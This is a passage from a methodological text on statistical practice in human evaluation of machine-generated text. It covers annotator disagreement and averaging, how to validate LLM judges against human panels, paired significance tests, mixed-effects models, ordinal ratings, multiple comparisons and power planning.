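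Three experts and five crowd workers rated the same SummEval summaries, and each panel agreed internally but measured something different. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that both panels' averages were reliable. One automatic judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. The experts' average predicted the crowd workers' average no better than the automatic judge did. The crowd workers were evidently responding to something in the summaries, but it was hardly related to what the experts judged, and hiring more crowd workers would only have measured it more precisely.

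Averaging over many texts also doesn't remove the tastes of a small panel, as the emoji study showed. In the study by Jafari and colleagues, the psychiatrists disagreed about what a good answer was. One of the eight criteria was whether an answer made the limits of AI clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 on this criterion, including 163 of the 170 answers that another psychiatrist gave a 4. In an interview, the stricter psychiatrist explained that an answer earned a high rating only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Their average ratings were 2.1 and 3.8, and averaging these gives about 3, which represents neither view.

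For this criterion, alpha was −0.20. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But the reliability of a single rating was slightly positive (0.09), so the negative alpha probably reflects the constant gap between the raters more than opposite rankings. A constant gap would cancel out when comparing two models. However, a rater who gives almost every answer a 2 hardly distinguishes between models, so including their scores shrinks the average difference between the models.

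### Whether disagreement is information

Some researchers object to averaging even when the average is precise. They argue that disagreement between annotators often reflects real differences in how people respond to a text, and that a single score hides those differences. If every reader gives system A's stories a 3, while half give system B's stories a 5 and half give them a 1, both systems have a mean of 3. But readers agree that A's stories are mediocre and are divided over B's, so a publisher of horror fiction and a public library might reasonably choose differently between the two systems.

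The objection is more serious when a minority would bear the consequences. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) summarises the concern that models trained and tested on combined labels reproduce the majority's perspective. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice because it decides whose standard a system must meet. Their psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on hallucinations and suicide and least about those on attention deficit disorder. Average deviation differed by a modest 0.14 of a point or so between suicide and attention deficit disorder, but a wrong score could do the most harm on answers about hallucinations and suicide. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* adds that language models generally agree more with the majority label of three coders than with the individual coders. Researchers who treat this as greater accuracy may be rewarding a model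 for ignoring defensible minority judgements.

This argument needs evidence that disagreement is more than carelessness. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people judged the emotions that various situations would cause, and each person's pattern of departures from the consensus on half of the situations recurred on the other half. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed a dataset in which four people decided whether one sentence followed from another, explained each answer, and reviewed all the answers two months later without knowing whose they were. According to their statistical models, a typical annotator departed from the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own answers. With four annotators, the second figure is uncertain (2% to 21%), but the results suggest that people often stand by an answer that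 the majority rejects.

Chew and colleagues propose testing whether a task has a single shared truth by measuring how often annotators accept each other's answers. If acceptance depends mainly on the item, some items are hard for everyone, and a combined label makes sense. If it depends mainly on who is judging whom, the annotators probably have different standards. Small evaluations usually can't include this test, because it needs a second round in which people review one another's work.

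Defenders of averaging can reply that a raw distribution mixes differences of opinion with mistakes, as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) also warns. Three ratings are too few to separate the two for a single text. If readers are evenly split between 1 and 5, all three annotators will give the same rating a quarter of the time, and the text will appear to be unanimously liked or disliked.

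A team comparing systems may only want to know which one its readers would rate higher on average. For that it needs a mean, whether the variation around the mean comes from careless ratings or from real differences of opinion. *T* was defined as the average opinion of a population, not as the one correct rating.

The reply holds only if the team states which population it means. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, three trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair of excerpts, and the two groups had different preferences. The machine would get 53% of the preferences if all 22 judgements were pooled, but 42% if the two groups had equal weight. Neither figure is a better estimate of what "people" prefer, because the choice between them depends on how much each group should count, which more ratings cannot settle.

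A mean over a stated population is a defensible way to choose between systems. A team can still publish the individual ratings with little extra effort and report how many annotators favoured each system. The case against averaging is much stronger when a score decides what happens to a single text, as in a safety filter, because a divided panel may be a good reason to ask for further review.

### Panels as a yardstick for automatic judges

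When a team wants a language model to take over the judging, it usually checks the model's scores against the averaged ratings of a human panel. The error left in those averages limits how good any judge can appear. A perfect judge would give each story exactly *T*, and its correlation with the average of *K* ratings would be

$$\frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_e^2/K}}=\sqrt{\rho_K}$$

In the running example, this maximum correlation is the square root of 0.45, or 0.67, with three judgements per story. It is 0.46 with a single judgement and 0.90 with 15. With three judgements, a judge with a correlation of 0.60 may therefore be close to perfect, and a requirement of 0.80 would be impossible to meet.

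*SCRIBE* (2026) uses this square root as its ceiling. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) instead uses the reliability itself, which would be 0.45 here. That ceiling is too low because reliability is the expected correlation between two panels whose ratings both contain error, and a perfect judge's ratings contain none.

A more modest standard for an automatic judge is how well one person does. In the running example, a single annotator's ratings would have a correlation of about 0.31 with the average of three others (the square root of 0.21 × 0.45). An automatic judge that reached 0.50 on the stories would therefore be better than one annotator but well short of perfect. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies the same formula to ratings of spoken English by 80 people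 and gets 0.60, close to the measured value of 0.62. In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), the language model GPT-5 matched the average opinion of a group about as well as the average of two people did.

Such comparisons can make a judge look better than it is when human agreement is low. Elangovan and colleagues tested Claude 3 Sonnet on about 10,000 pairs of sentences. Five people had decided, for each pair, whether one sentence followed from the other. Alpha was 0.70 between the people and 0.72 between the model's majority answer and theirs. The model therefore seemed to do as well as a person, but these overall figures combined two very different patterns.

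| Sentence pairs | Alpha between people | Alpha between model and human majority |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Fewer than four agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The model did worse than people on the clear cases and seemed to do better on the disputed ones. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that noisy human labels make a model look better than it is. They also show that a judge who answers at random can seem as good as people when the people disagree, because if two annotators give different answers, a third can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

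However, the table exaggerates the model's shortfall on the clear cases. The five people have an alpha of 1.00 on these pairs because the pairs were chosen so that all five agreed, and a sixth person would probably have disagreed with them sometimes too. On the disputed pairs, the comparison favours the model because its figure compares one majority with another, while the human figure compares individuals. On the SummEval summaries with the least agreement about coherence, another model, Mistral Large, had an alpha of 0.55 with the experts' median but only 0.36 with one expert. The experts' alpha with one another was 0.19.

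Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for texts with high and low human agreement. They also propose grouping texts by their median human rating and measuring, within each group, how much the distribution of the model's ratings differs from that of all the human ratings. This can reveal patterns that don't show up in a correlation. For example, Mistral Large never gave a summary a 1 for coherence and almost never a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for about a quarter of the summaries. But serious errors on a few texts can go unnoticed within a group.

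### Replacing one of three annotators

*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model could replace one member of a panel. The test draws a random sample of the texts with replacement, takes three human ratings for each, and calculates alpha. It then replaces one of the three ratings with the model's and recalculates alpha. It repeats this several hundred times and passes the model if alpha almost never falls by more than a tenth of the gap between human alpha and 1. If human alpha is 0.60, the margin is 0.04. The same people don't have to rate every text, so the test would also work with the block design.

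In simulations with 100 texts, 88% of the models that were more accurate than the human annotators passed the test. With 200 texts, 98% did. Fewer than 5% of the less accurate models passed in either case. Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With standard instructions, the models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35.3%). When each model could use whichever of up to five sets of instructions worked best, they passed in 95 (47.3%), though this figure is somewhat generous because each model had several attempts. The result depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set of judgements about persuasiveness.

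Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts are often enough for the test, but they advise using it only when human alpha is at least 0.2. When alpha was below about 0.1, a model that answered at random sometimes passed, because replacing one person's noisy judgements with random ones changes little. The stories in the running example have an alpha of 0.21, just above the recommended minimum.

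The test can't detect errors that the model shares with the annotators, and the choice of panel still matters just as much. Narayanan's two panels would give opposite impressions of the same judge, and correcting for the panels' noise would not reveal the problem, because both sets of averages were reliable. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test against the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed when tested against each of 13 demographic groups separately.

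Passing also means only that the model can replace one annotator out of three. If a team replaced all three with repeated runs of the same model, the errors would no longer be independent. In the study of inserted advertisements, averaging repeated judgements by GPT-5 helped only a little, while adding people helped substantially. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also notes that correlated errors can make a large panel of models equivalent to a small number of independent judges. If the errors of any two runs have a correlation of *r*, the equivalent number is

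$$\frac{K}{1+(K-1)r}$$

When repeated runs have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three of them gives the same precision as 1.5 independent judges, and averaging a thousand gives less precision than two.

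## Paired significance tests on averaged ratings

In the running example, B leads by 0.2 of a point with one set of prompts and three annotators. The standard error of this lead is the standard deviation it would have over many repeats of the study, each with new prompts and new annotators. A significance test compares the lead with an estimate of this standard error, so a poor estimate makes the test misleading.

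### What pairing removes

When the same three annotators read both stories for every prompt, B's lead on prompt *p* is

$$d_p = (S_B - S_A) + \left[(SP)_{Bp} - (SP)_{Ap}\right] + \overline{(SA)_{Ba} - (SA)_{Aa}} + \overline{E_{Bpa} - E_{Apa}}$$

where the bars stand for averages over the annotators. The prompt effect and the annotators' leniency have cancelled out. The standard error of the average lead over *N* prompts and *R* annotators is

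$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{SP}}{N}+\frac{\sigma^2_{SA}}{R}+\frac{\sigma^2_E}{NR}\right)}$$

With 100 prompts, three annotators and the variances from the running example, this is the square root of 2 × (0.002 + 0.010 + 0.0027), or 0.17. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) do the same arithmetic for psychology experiments in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. A paired comparison removes a participant's general level but not their individual response to one of the conditions.

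If each system had its own three annotators, differences in their leniency would no longer cancel. They would add 2 × 0.27/3, or 0.18, to the variance, and the standard error would be 0.46. A lead of 0.2 would then be very weak evidence that one system was better, since one strict annotator among A's three could produce it.

Using the same annotators matters far more here than using the same prompts. If the three annotators read B's stories for one set of 100 prompts and A's stories for another, the standard error would rise only from 0.171 to 0.177. Differences between prompts are averaged over 100 prompts, but differences in leniency are averaged over only three annotators.

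### Five tests on eight prompts

Suppose the team has finished only eight prompts. B's lead on each prompt is the difference between two averages, each taken over three annotators' ratings. The eight leads are 0.67, 1.00, 0.33, −0.33, 1.33, 0.33, −0.67 and 1.00, and their mean is 0.46.

The paired t-test divides the mean by a standard error estimated from the spread of the differences:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt N}=\frac{0.458}{0.689/\sqrt 8}=1.88$$

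Here *s*_d is the standard deviation of the eight differences. Eight differences give seven degrees of freedom, so *t* must reach 2.36 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.10. The test assumes the differences are independent and come from a normal distribution. Averages of 5-point ratings can't be exactly normal, but the mean of 100 independent differences is nearly always close to normal, by the central limit theorem. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing*, Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2018) say they believe researchers rely on this theorem when they use the t-test for average scores, but that they had never seen a paper in the field discuss it.

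The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. B is ahead on six prompts and behind on two. A fair coin gives at least six heads in eight tosses 14% of the time, and doubling this to allow for a lead in either direction gives p = 0.29. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it counts a lead of 0.33 the same as a lead of 1.33. With eight prompts, the result would be significant only if one system led on all of them. If the differences are normally distributed, a sign test needs about 157 prompts to be as sensitive as a t-test with 100. The sign test can also favour a different system from the t-test, for example if B is slightly better on most prompts but much worse on a few.

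The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the relative sizes of the differences. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and gives tied differences their average rank. The three differences of 0.33 get rank 2, the two of 0.67 get 4.5, the two of 1.00 get 6.5 and the 1.33 gets 8. The two prompts that A won have ranks 2 and 4.5, which add up to 6.5, while B's ranks add up to 29.5. If each difference were equally likely to favor either system, independently of the others, all 256 patterns of signs would be equally likely. A's ranks would add up to 6.5 or less in 18 of them, and B's would in another 18, so p = 36/256, or 0.14. Software often uses a normal approximation when there are ties, which gives 0.10 here, or 0.12 with a continuity correction. The test assumes that the differences would be symmetric around zero if the systems were equally good.

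The sign-flip permutation test applies the same idea to the differences themselves. If it makes no difference which system wrote which story, each lead could equally have had the opposite sign. The team calculates the mean lead for each of the 256 patterns of signs and counts the patterns where it is at least 0.46 in either direction. There are again 36, so p is 0.14. With 100 prompts there are too many patterns to list, so a computer tries several thousand at random. Steen and Markert call this the approximate randomization test.

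For the paired bootstrap, the team draws eight differences at random from the original eight, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It does this thousands of times. B fails to lead in 3.1% of all possible draws, and doubling this gives a p-value of about 0.06. This is probably too low, because the method treats the eight differences as the whole population, and such a small sample tends to vary less than the population does. Dror and colleagues consider the bootstrap the wrong choice for a small test set.

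| Test | What it uses | Assumption besides independence | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Size of each difference | The mean is roughly normal | 0.10 |
| Sign test | Direction only | None about shape | 0.29 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Direction and rank | Symmetry around zero if the systems are equal | 0.14 |
| Sign-flip permutation | Size of each difference | Symmetry around zero if the systems are equal | 0.14 |
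| Paired bootstrap | Size of each difference | The sample resembles the population | 0.06 |

Running all five tests and reporting the lowest p-value overstates the evidence, so a team should choose its test before looking at the results. The choice usually matters less with 100 prompts, because the t-test, the permutation test and the bootstrap then tend to give similar results. The Wilcoxon result is rarely very different unless the differences are very skewed.

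### Preferences and ties

If the annotators choose between two stories instead of rating them, the sign test becomes a binomial test on the choices. If one annotator compares the stories for 100 prompts and prefers B's story 60 times, p is 0.057. With 61 preferences for B, p is 0.035. For yes/no judgements of single stories, such as whether each is coherent, McNemar's test is similar. It excludes the prompts on which both stories pass or both fail, and compares how often only A's story passes with how often only B's does.

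Researchers should decide in advance how to handle ties. If the annotator prefers B's story on 48 prompts and A's on 32, and can't choose on the other 20, the usual practice is to drop the ties and test 48 out of 80, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. Splitting the ties evenly between the systems gives 58 out of 100 and a p-value of about 0.13. Dropping ties is legitimate, but a paper should report how many there were, because a score of 15 to 5 with 80 ties is significant (p = 0.04) even though the annotator saw no difference on four prompts out of five.

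Averaged ratings also produce ties. In the running example, the two systems would have the same three-annotator average on about 13 of the 100 prompts. The sign test and the usual form of the Wilcoxon test drop these prompts, while the t-test and the permutation test count them as differences of zero.

### Three hundred ratings, a hundred prompts, three people

All five tests assume that the differences are independent. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain the assumption with an invented trial of two cat-food recipes. The manufacturer records 56 meals, 28 of each recipe, eaten by only seven cats. A t-test that treats every meal as independent gives p = 0.09. But a cat that dislikes liver will dislike it every time, so its later liver meals add little information about cats in general.

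In the running example, each system has 300 ratings, three for each of 100 prompts. If B happens to write a very good lighthouse story, all three annotators will tend to rate it highly, so their ratings are not independent evidence that B is better. A paired test that treats the three annotators' differences for each prompt as separate observations gives a standard error of about 0.08 instead of the correct 0.17.

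The same mistake is easy to make with preferences. Suppose three annotators each vote on 100 prompts and B wins 171 of the 300 votes (57%). A binomial test on the votes gives a p-value of about 0.02. If all three annotators had agreed on every prompt, the evidence would be 57 wins out of 100, which gives a p-value of 0.19.

Averaging the three ratings of each story before the test leaves one difference per prompt, so the annotators' shared reaction to a story no longer counts three times. But all 100 differences still come from the same three people. If one annotator likes B's style and rates every B story 0.3 higher for it, every difference rises by 0.1, and so does the mean, but the spread of the differences stays the same. A paired test estimates its standard error from that spread, so the standard error doesn't account for the annotator's preference.

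The variance that the test estimates is

$$\frac{2\sigma^2_{SP}+2\sigma^2_E/R}{N}=\frac{0.40+0.53}{100}=0.0093$$

which gives a standard error of 0.097. The correct figure is 0.171, because the annotators' preferences add 2 × 0.03/3, or 0.02, to the variance of the lead.

The difference is significant when the lead exceeds 1.96 × 0.097, or 0.19. If the systems were equally good, the lead would still vary from study to study with a standard deviation of 0.171, so 0.19 is only 1.11 standard deviations from zero. If the lead is normally distributed, the test's false positive rate would be about 27% instead of the nominal 5%. Treating all 300 differences as independent would raise this to about 35%, so averaging per prompt solves only part of the problem. Steen and Markert found a rate of about 40% in simulations based on their own ratings.

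B's lead of 0.2 is just above the threshold, with a p-value of about 0.04. With the correct standard error, the p-value would be about 0.24.

Collecting more prompts raises the false positive rate. With 1,000 prompts and the same three annotators, the test's standard error would shrink to 0.03 while the correct standard error would still be 0.14, so the false positive rate would be about 68%. The lead would be slightly more precise, but the test would greatly exaggerate its precision.

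The emoji study shows the same problem in real ratings. Sadab and Sakhawat calculated an F ratio, which compares the variation between the systems' averages with the variation expected by chance. F was 18.62 (p < 10⁻¹⁶) when they estimated the chance variation from the residual, as a paired test on averaged scores in effect does. It was 0.59 (p = 0.76) when they estimated the chance variation from the annotators' differing preferences for systems.

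Prompts may not be independent either. Dror and colleagues note that test sets in language research often contain sentences from the same article or author, and they leave open how to correct for this. If the team took 20 of its prompts from one horror-writing forum, a system that writes horror well would have an advantage on all 20. Annotators' standards can also drift during a long session. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* questions whether its own human ratings are independent, because the annotators may have learned while rating.

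### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model estimates the system effect and the variation between annotators and between prompts at the same time. It treats the annotators and prompts as samples from larger populations, much like the variance model of the running example. In the notation of lme4, a widely used statistics package, the model for this design is

`rating ~ system + (system | annotator) + (system | prompt)`

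The first term in brackets lets each annotator have their own leniency (a random intercept) and their own preference between the systems (a random slope). The second does the same for prompts. The analysis uses the individual ratings without averaging them first.

The slopes are essential. A model with only the intercepts `(1 | annotator)` and `(1 | prompt)` accounts for leniency and prompt difficulty, which already cancel in a paired design, but not for preferences, which remain. Its false positive rate in the running example would be about 37%, higher than that of a t-test on the averages. Barr and colleagues say such models can have "catastrophically high" error rates. They recommend including every random effect that the design allows, and Steen and Markert followed this advice when they analysed their summaries.

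Others consider this advice too strict. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that the full model is often too complex for the data, so the software fails to find a stable solution. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) add in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that the full model can make real differences harder to detect. Their objection is reasonable for an experiment with many participants and many possible effects. But in a small evaluation, the annotators' preferences are the hardest effect to estimate and the most dangerous to leave out. With three annotators, the software may well estimate the variance of these preferences as zero, and a team that then dropped the term would reintroduce the original problem.

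Larger panels can show that such preferences exist. In *Audio Turing Test* (2025), listeners judged how human several Chinese speech synthesizers sounded. In a mixed model, the estimated standard deviation was 0.234 for listeners' general leniency and 0.108 for their preferences for particular systems, both with narrow uncertainty ranges. The preferences varied nearly half as much as leniency, compared with a third as much in the running example.

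Even the right model is limited by having only three annotators. If its p-value comes from a normal distribution, B would need a lead of about 0.34 in the running example to reach significance. But the normal distribution treats the variation between annotators as known, when the model has to estimate it from three people. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, criticise Card and colleagues for using it this way and recommend software that approximates the correct degrees of freedom. With that correction, B would need a lead of roughly 0.6, three times what the team found.

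### Simpler ways to allow for annotators

A team can get valid p-values from an ordinary test if it plans the study in blocks. In the 60-annotator version of the running example, the team averages the differences for the five prompts in each block and runs a t-test on the 20 block averages. These averages are independent because no two blocks share an annotator or a prompt. A group's preference for one system shows up as variation between blocks. The standard error is 0.10 instead of 0.17 because the preferences average out over 60 people. B's lead of 0.2 would give a p-value of about 0.06.

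Steen and Markert recommend either this method or a mixed-effects model. They warn that blocks must be planned from the start. If crowd workers can take as many texts as they like, their work will overlap too irregularly to divide into independent groups afterwards.

If three people have already rated every output, the team can calculate each person's average lead for B and run a t-test on the three leads. With two degrees of freedom, *t* has to reach 4.30 to be significant, which in the running example means a lead of nearly 0.7. This test allows for differences between annotators but treats the 100 prompts as fixed. Psycholinguists treated the words in their experiments the same way for many years, testing only whether a result would hold for other participants, until the psychologist Herbert Clark objected in 1973. Evaluations of generated text usually have the opposite problem, because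 they test over prompts and treat the annotators as fixed.

Resampling can also account for differences between annotators, if there are enough of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two models by resampling real safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, all by the same 123 people. They either drew whole annotators, keeping each person's ratings together, or drew ratings separately for each conversation, as if different people had judged each one. With 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.045 with the first method and 0.019 with the second. The second p-value is lower only because that method ignores the annotators' consistent habits.

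Resampling annotators with replacement is not much use for a panel of three. A resampled panel often includes the same person more than once, and the variance between resampled panels is on average only two-thirds of the variance between real panels of three.

The easiest remedy is to limit the conclusion. The paired test on averaged ratings is valid for the claim that these three annotators, on prompts like these, would rate B's stories higher on average. Their preferences are then part of what the team is measuring, not a source of error. This limited conclusion may be all a publisher needs if the annotators are the three editors who will use the system. It does not suit most research papers, which make the broader claim that B writes better stories.

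### Are the steps on the scale equal?

Averaging and subtracting ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Strictly, a 5-point scale is ordinal, meaning that a 4 is better than a 3, but by an unknown amount. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a count of 68 out of 85 recent papers that analysed ordinal ratings as if the steps were equal.

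The dispute about whether this is acceptable has lasted nearly a century, according to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), which argues for ordinal methods in human-computer interaction research. Williams (2021) notes in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that psychology students still learn S. S. Stevens's levels of measurement and his rules for analysing each one.

Unequal steps between ratings can change which system wins. Suppose a reader values the five ratings at 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so the step from 1 (unreadable) to 2 (merely bad) is worth three times as much as any other. All of A's stories get a 3, while 55% of B's get a 5 and 45% get a 1. B has the higher mean rating, 3.2 against 3.0, but A's stories are worth more to this reader on average, 4.0 against 3.3. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) proves that averaging can reverse a true preference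 in this way. Standardizing each annotator's ratings doesn't help, because it stretches or shrinks all of that annotator's steps by the same factor.

Howcroft and Rieser recommend an ordinal mixed-effects model. It assumes that annotators place each text on a continuous internal scale and report a 4, say, when the text falls between two thresholds. The probability of rating *i* is

$$P(Y=i)=\Phi(\tau_i-\eta)-\Phi(\tau_{i-1}-\eta)$$

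where η is the sum of the system, annotator and prompt effects, the τs are the thresholds, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the steps can have different widths. It needs the individual ratings, since an average of 3.67 is not a point on the scale.

Howcroft and Rieser compared this ordinal model with an ordinary mixed-effects model by simulating evaluations based on several real datasets. The ordinal model was always more likely to detect a real difference, and it did about as well with 50 items as the ordinary model did with 100. However, the simulated ratings came from an ordinal model of the same kind, so its assumptions were correct by design. The simulated systems also always differed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the ordinal model would produce more false positives when systems are equally good.

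The t-test is also defensible, because it needs the mean difference to be roughly normally distributed but doesn't need the steps on the rating scale to represent equal differences in quality. The team can use it to test whether B gets higher average ratings, though a higher average may not mean better stories. An ordinal model doesn't fully remove this doubt. In its usual form, it assumes that the two systems' texts differ only by a shift up or down the internal scale. That would be wrong for a system like B in the last example, which produces both very good and very bad stories.

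A simple table of the ratings is often enough to tell whether unequal steps affect which system has the higher average. If B has a larger share of 5s than A, a larger share of ratings of 4 or above, and so on down the scale, B has the higher average however wide the steps are. If A leads at some of these cutoffs and B at others, as in the example, the winner depends on how much readers mind a bad story, and the paper should say so. For a team with three annotators, unequal steps are probably a smaller problem than the annotators' preferences, which an ordinal model without random slopes also ignores.

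### Several criteria and several systems

Most evaluations use more than one criterion. If a team tests five independent criteria, each at the 5% level, and the systems are equally good on all of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The chance is usually lower in practice because annotators who like a story tend to rate it highly on every criterion, but it is still well above 5%.

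Suppose the p-values for five criteria are 0.004, 0.012, 0.030, 0.041 and 0.20. Four are below 0.05, but only the first is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Holm's procedure is less severe but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The first two pass and the third, 0.030, fails against 0.017. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would count three differences as significant, because it is designed only to limit the expected share of false positives among the reported differences.

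Few papers correct for multiple comparisons. Dror and colleagues found that only three of 110 conference papers from 2017 that used several datasets had done so. A team can avoid much of the problem by naming one main criterion before the study begins and treating the rest as secondary.

No correction for multiple testing is needed if the team will claim success only when every test is significant. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* uses this rule to test whether human-written continuations are better than those from five automatic methods, judging several criteria jointly. The rule is demanding, but a result that passes it can still be fragile. In that study, the conclusion would remain significant only if at most one prompt came from a different population than the rest.

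Comparing many systems also produces spurious significant differences. Eight systems form 28 pairs, so a test with a true 5% false-positive rate would find 1.4 significant differences on average even if all eight were equally good. In the emoji study, 13 pairs remained significant after Holm's procedure, because correcting for the number of tests does not correct a standard error that is too small.

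### Confidence intervals

A p-value doesn't show how large the difference might be. For the eight prompts, the 95% confidence interval from the t-test is

$$0.46 \pm 2.36\times 0.24$$

or from −0.12 to 1.03. The p-value of 0.10 might tempt a reader to conclude that the systems are equally good. But the interval includes a lead of a full point, which would be a huge improvement on a 5-point scale, so the study is simply too small to tell. In a very large study the opposite can happen. A lead of 0.03 may be highly significant and still too small for any reader to notice, and the interval would make that obvious.

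A standard error that is too small makes the confidence interval too narrow. With the paired test's standard error of 0.097, the interval for B's lead of 0.2 in the full study runs from 0.01 to 0.39. With the correct standard error of 0.171, it runs from −0.14 to 0.54. The second interval assumes that the team knows how much annotators' preferences vary. If the team has to estimate that from its own three annotators, the interval widens to roughly −0.4 to 0.8.

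## Simulations of false positives, power and the split between texts and annotators

A team that runs one study can't tell how much one system's lead over another would vary with different prompts and annotators. Repeating the study a thousand times with real people would be too expensive, so researchers use simulations. They estimate from real ratings how much annotators and texts vary, generate thousands of artificial studies with the same variation, and count how often each design gives the right answer.

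### False positives when the systems are equal

Steen and Markert based their simulations on the summary experiment in which agreement was poor but system scores were stable. Each task had 1,500 judgements by 60 workers. For each task, the table gives alpha and the correlation between random halves of the data.

| Task | Alpha | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, rating | 0.22 | 0.96 |
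| Coherence, ranking | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Repetitiveness, rating | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Repetitiveness, ranking | 0.18 | 0.91 |

Alpha varies by a factor of more than two, but the correlation between halves hardly changes, because each half still averages about 150 judgements per system. Annotators agreed more when ranking than when rating on coherence, but less on repetitiveness. Most summaries contained no repetition, so workers who had to rank them without ties probably chose an arbitrary order.

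Steen and Markert then fitted a mixed-effects model to the ratings to estimate how much workers and articles varied. They set the differences between systems to zero, kept all the other variation, and generated 2,000 artificial studies for each design. Every design had 100 articles and three judgements per summary, but the total number of annotators ranged from three to 300.

With three annotators, both the t-test and the permutation test gave a significant result in about 40% of the studies, eight times the nominal 5%. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about three percentage points too high. It fell to 5% only when each annotator judged a single article and the test used one average per article. The rate in the running example is 27%, which is lower than 40%, so the illustrative variances probably don't exaggerate the problem.

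### Planning for power

A test with the correct false positive rate can still miss a real difference. Power is the probability of finding one, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of all readers prefer system B. A study that asks 100 readers for one judgement each will find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a study with 25 readers will find one only about 30% of the time.

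They recommend simulating a study before running it. The team picks a difference it wants to be able to detect, takes plausible variances from a pilot study or earlier data, and generates an artificial dataset of the intended size. It then applies the planned test, repeats the process many times, and counts how often the result is significant in the right direction. The inputs are partly guesses, so it makes sense to try several values. The difference should not be the one observed in the finished study, because power calculated from that difference adds no information beyond the p-value.

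For rating studies, Card and colleagues estimated the variances from six sets of ratings of machine-written text, including summaries and translations. They converted all ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and chose a high-variance setting, typical of most of these datasets, and a low-variance one. In the high-variance setting, the usual design of three annotators and 100 items had adequate power only for differences of about 0.2 or more. A difference of 0.2 is 0.8 of a point on a 5-point scale, four times B's lead in the running example. In the low-variance setting, adequate power to detect a difference of 0.05, which equals B's lead of 0.2 of a point, required ten or more ratings for each of 100 items.

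Card and colleagues conclude that studies need more annotators per text. However, every annotator in their simulations rates every text, so ten judgements per text also means ten annotators in total, and the simulations can't show whether the extra judgements or the extra annotators help. The variance formula separates the two effects, and the table below applies it to their published settings, converted to a 5-point scale, and to the running example. The second column gives the standard deviation between annotators in how far they favour one system over the other. The remaining columns give the smallest true difference between the systems that a study would detect with 80% power, which is 2.8 times the standard error.

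| Setting | Annotators' preferences | 3 annotators, 100 prompts | 3 annotators, 1,000 prompts | 10 annotators, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low variance | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Running example | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| High variance | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

Increasing the number of prompts from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold only a little if the same three annotators read them all. Using ten annotators on the original 100 prompts lowers it by a third or more, with only a third as many judgements as the 1,000-prompt design. The thresholds given for three annotators are too low, because a real study has to estimate the annotators' preferences from just those three people.

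Low power also distorts significant results. With three annotators and the correct standard error of 0.171, a lead must exceed 0.34 to be significant in the running example. If B's true lead is 0.2, about one study in five will find a significant lead, and these leads will average 0.43, more than twice the true value. If B's true lead is only 0.05, about one significant result in five will favour A, the worse system. Card and colleagues warn about both exaggerated leads and leads for the wrong system.

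Good agreement doesn't guarantee adequate power. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) split each reference summary into single facts. Instead of giving general ratings, crowd workers marked which facts a system's summary contained. Alpha was about 0.75, far higher than in most evaluations of generated text. They grouped pairs of systems by their difference on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with the reference summary. For pairs that differed by one to two points, power was only about 0.20 with 100 articles and 0.50 with 500. Samples of the usual size, 50 to 100 articles, reached a power of 0.80 only for differences of more than five points. Much of the remaining noise probably came from the articles, since each of two similar systems will do better on some of them.

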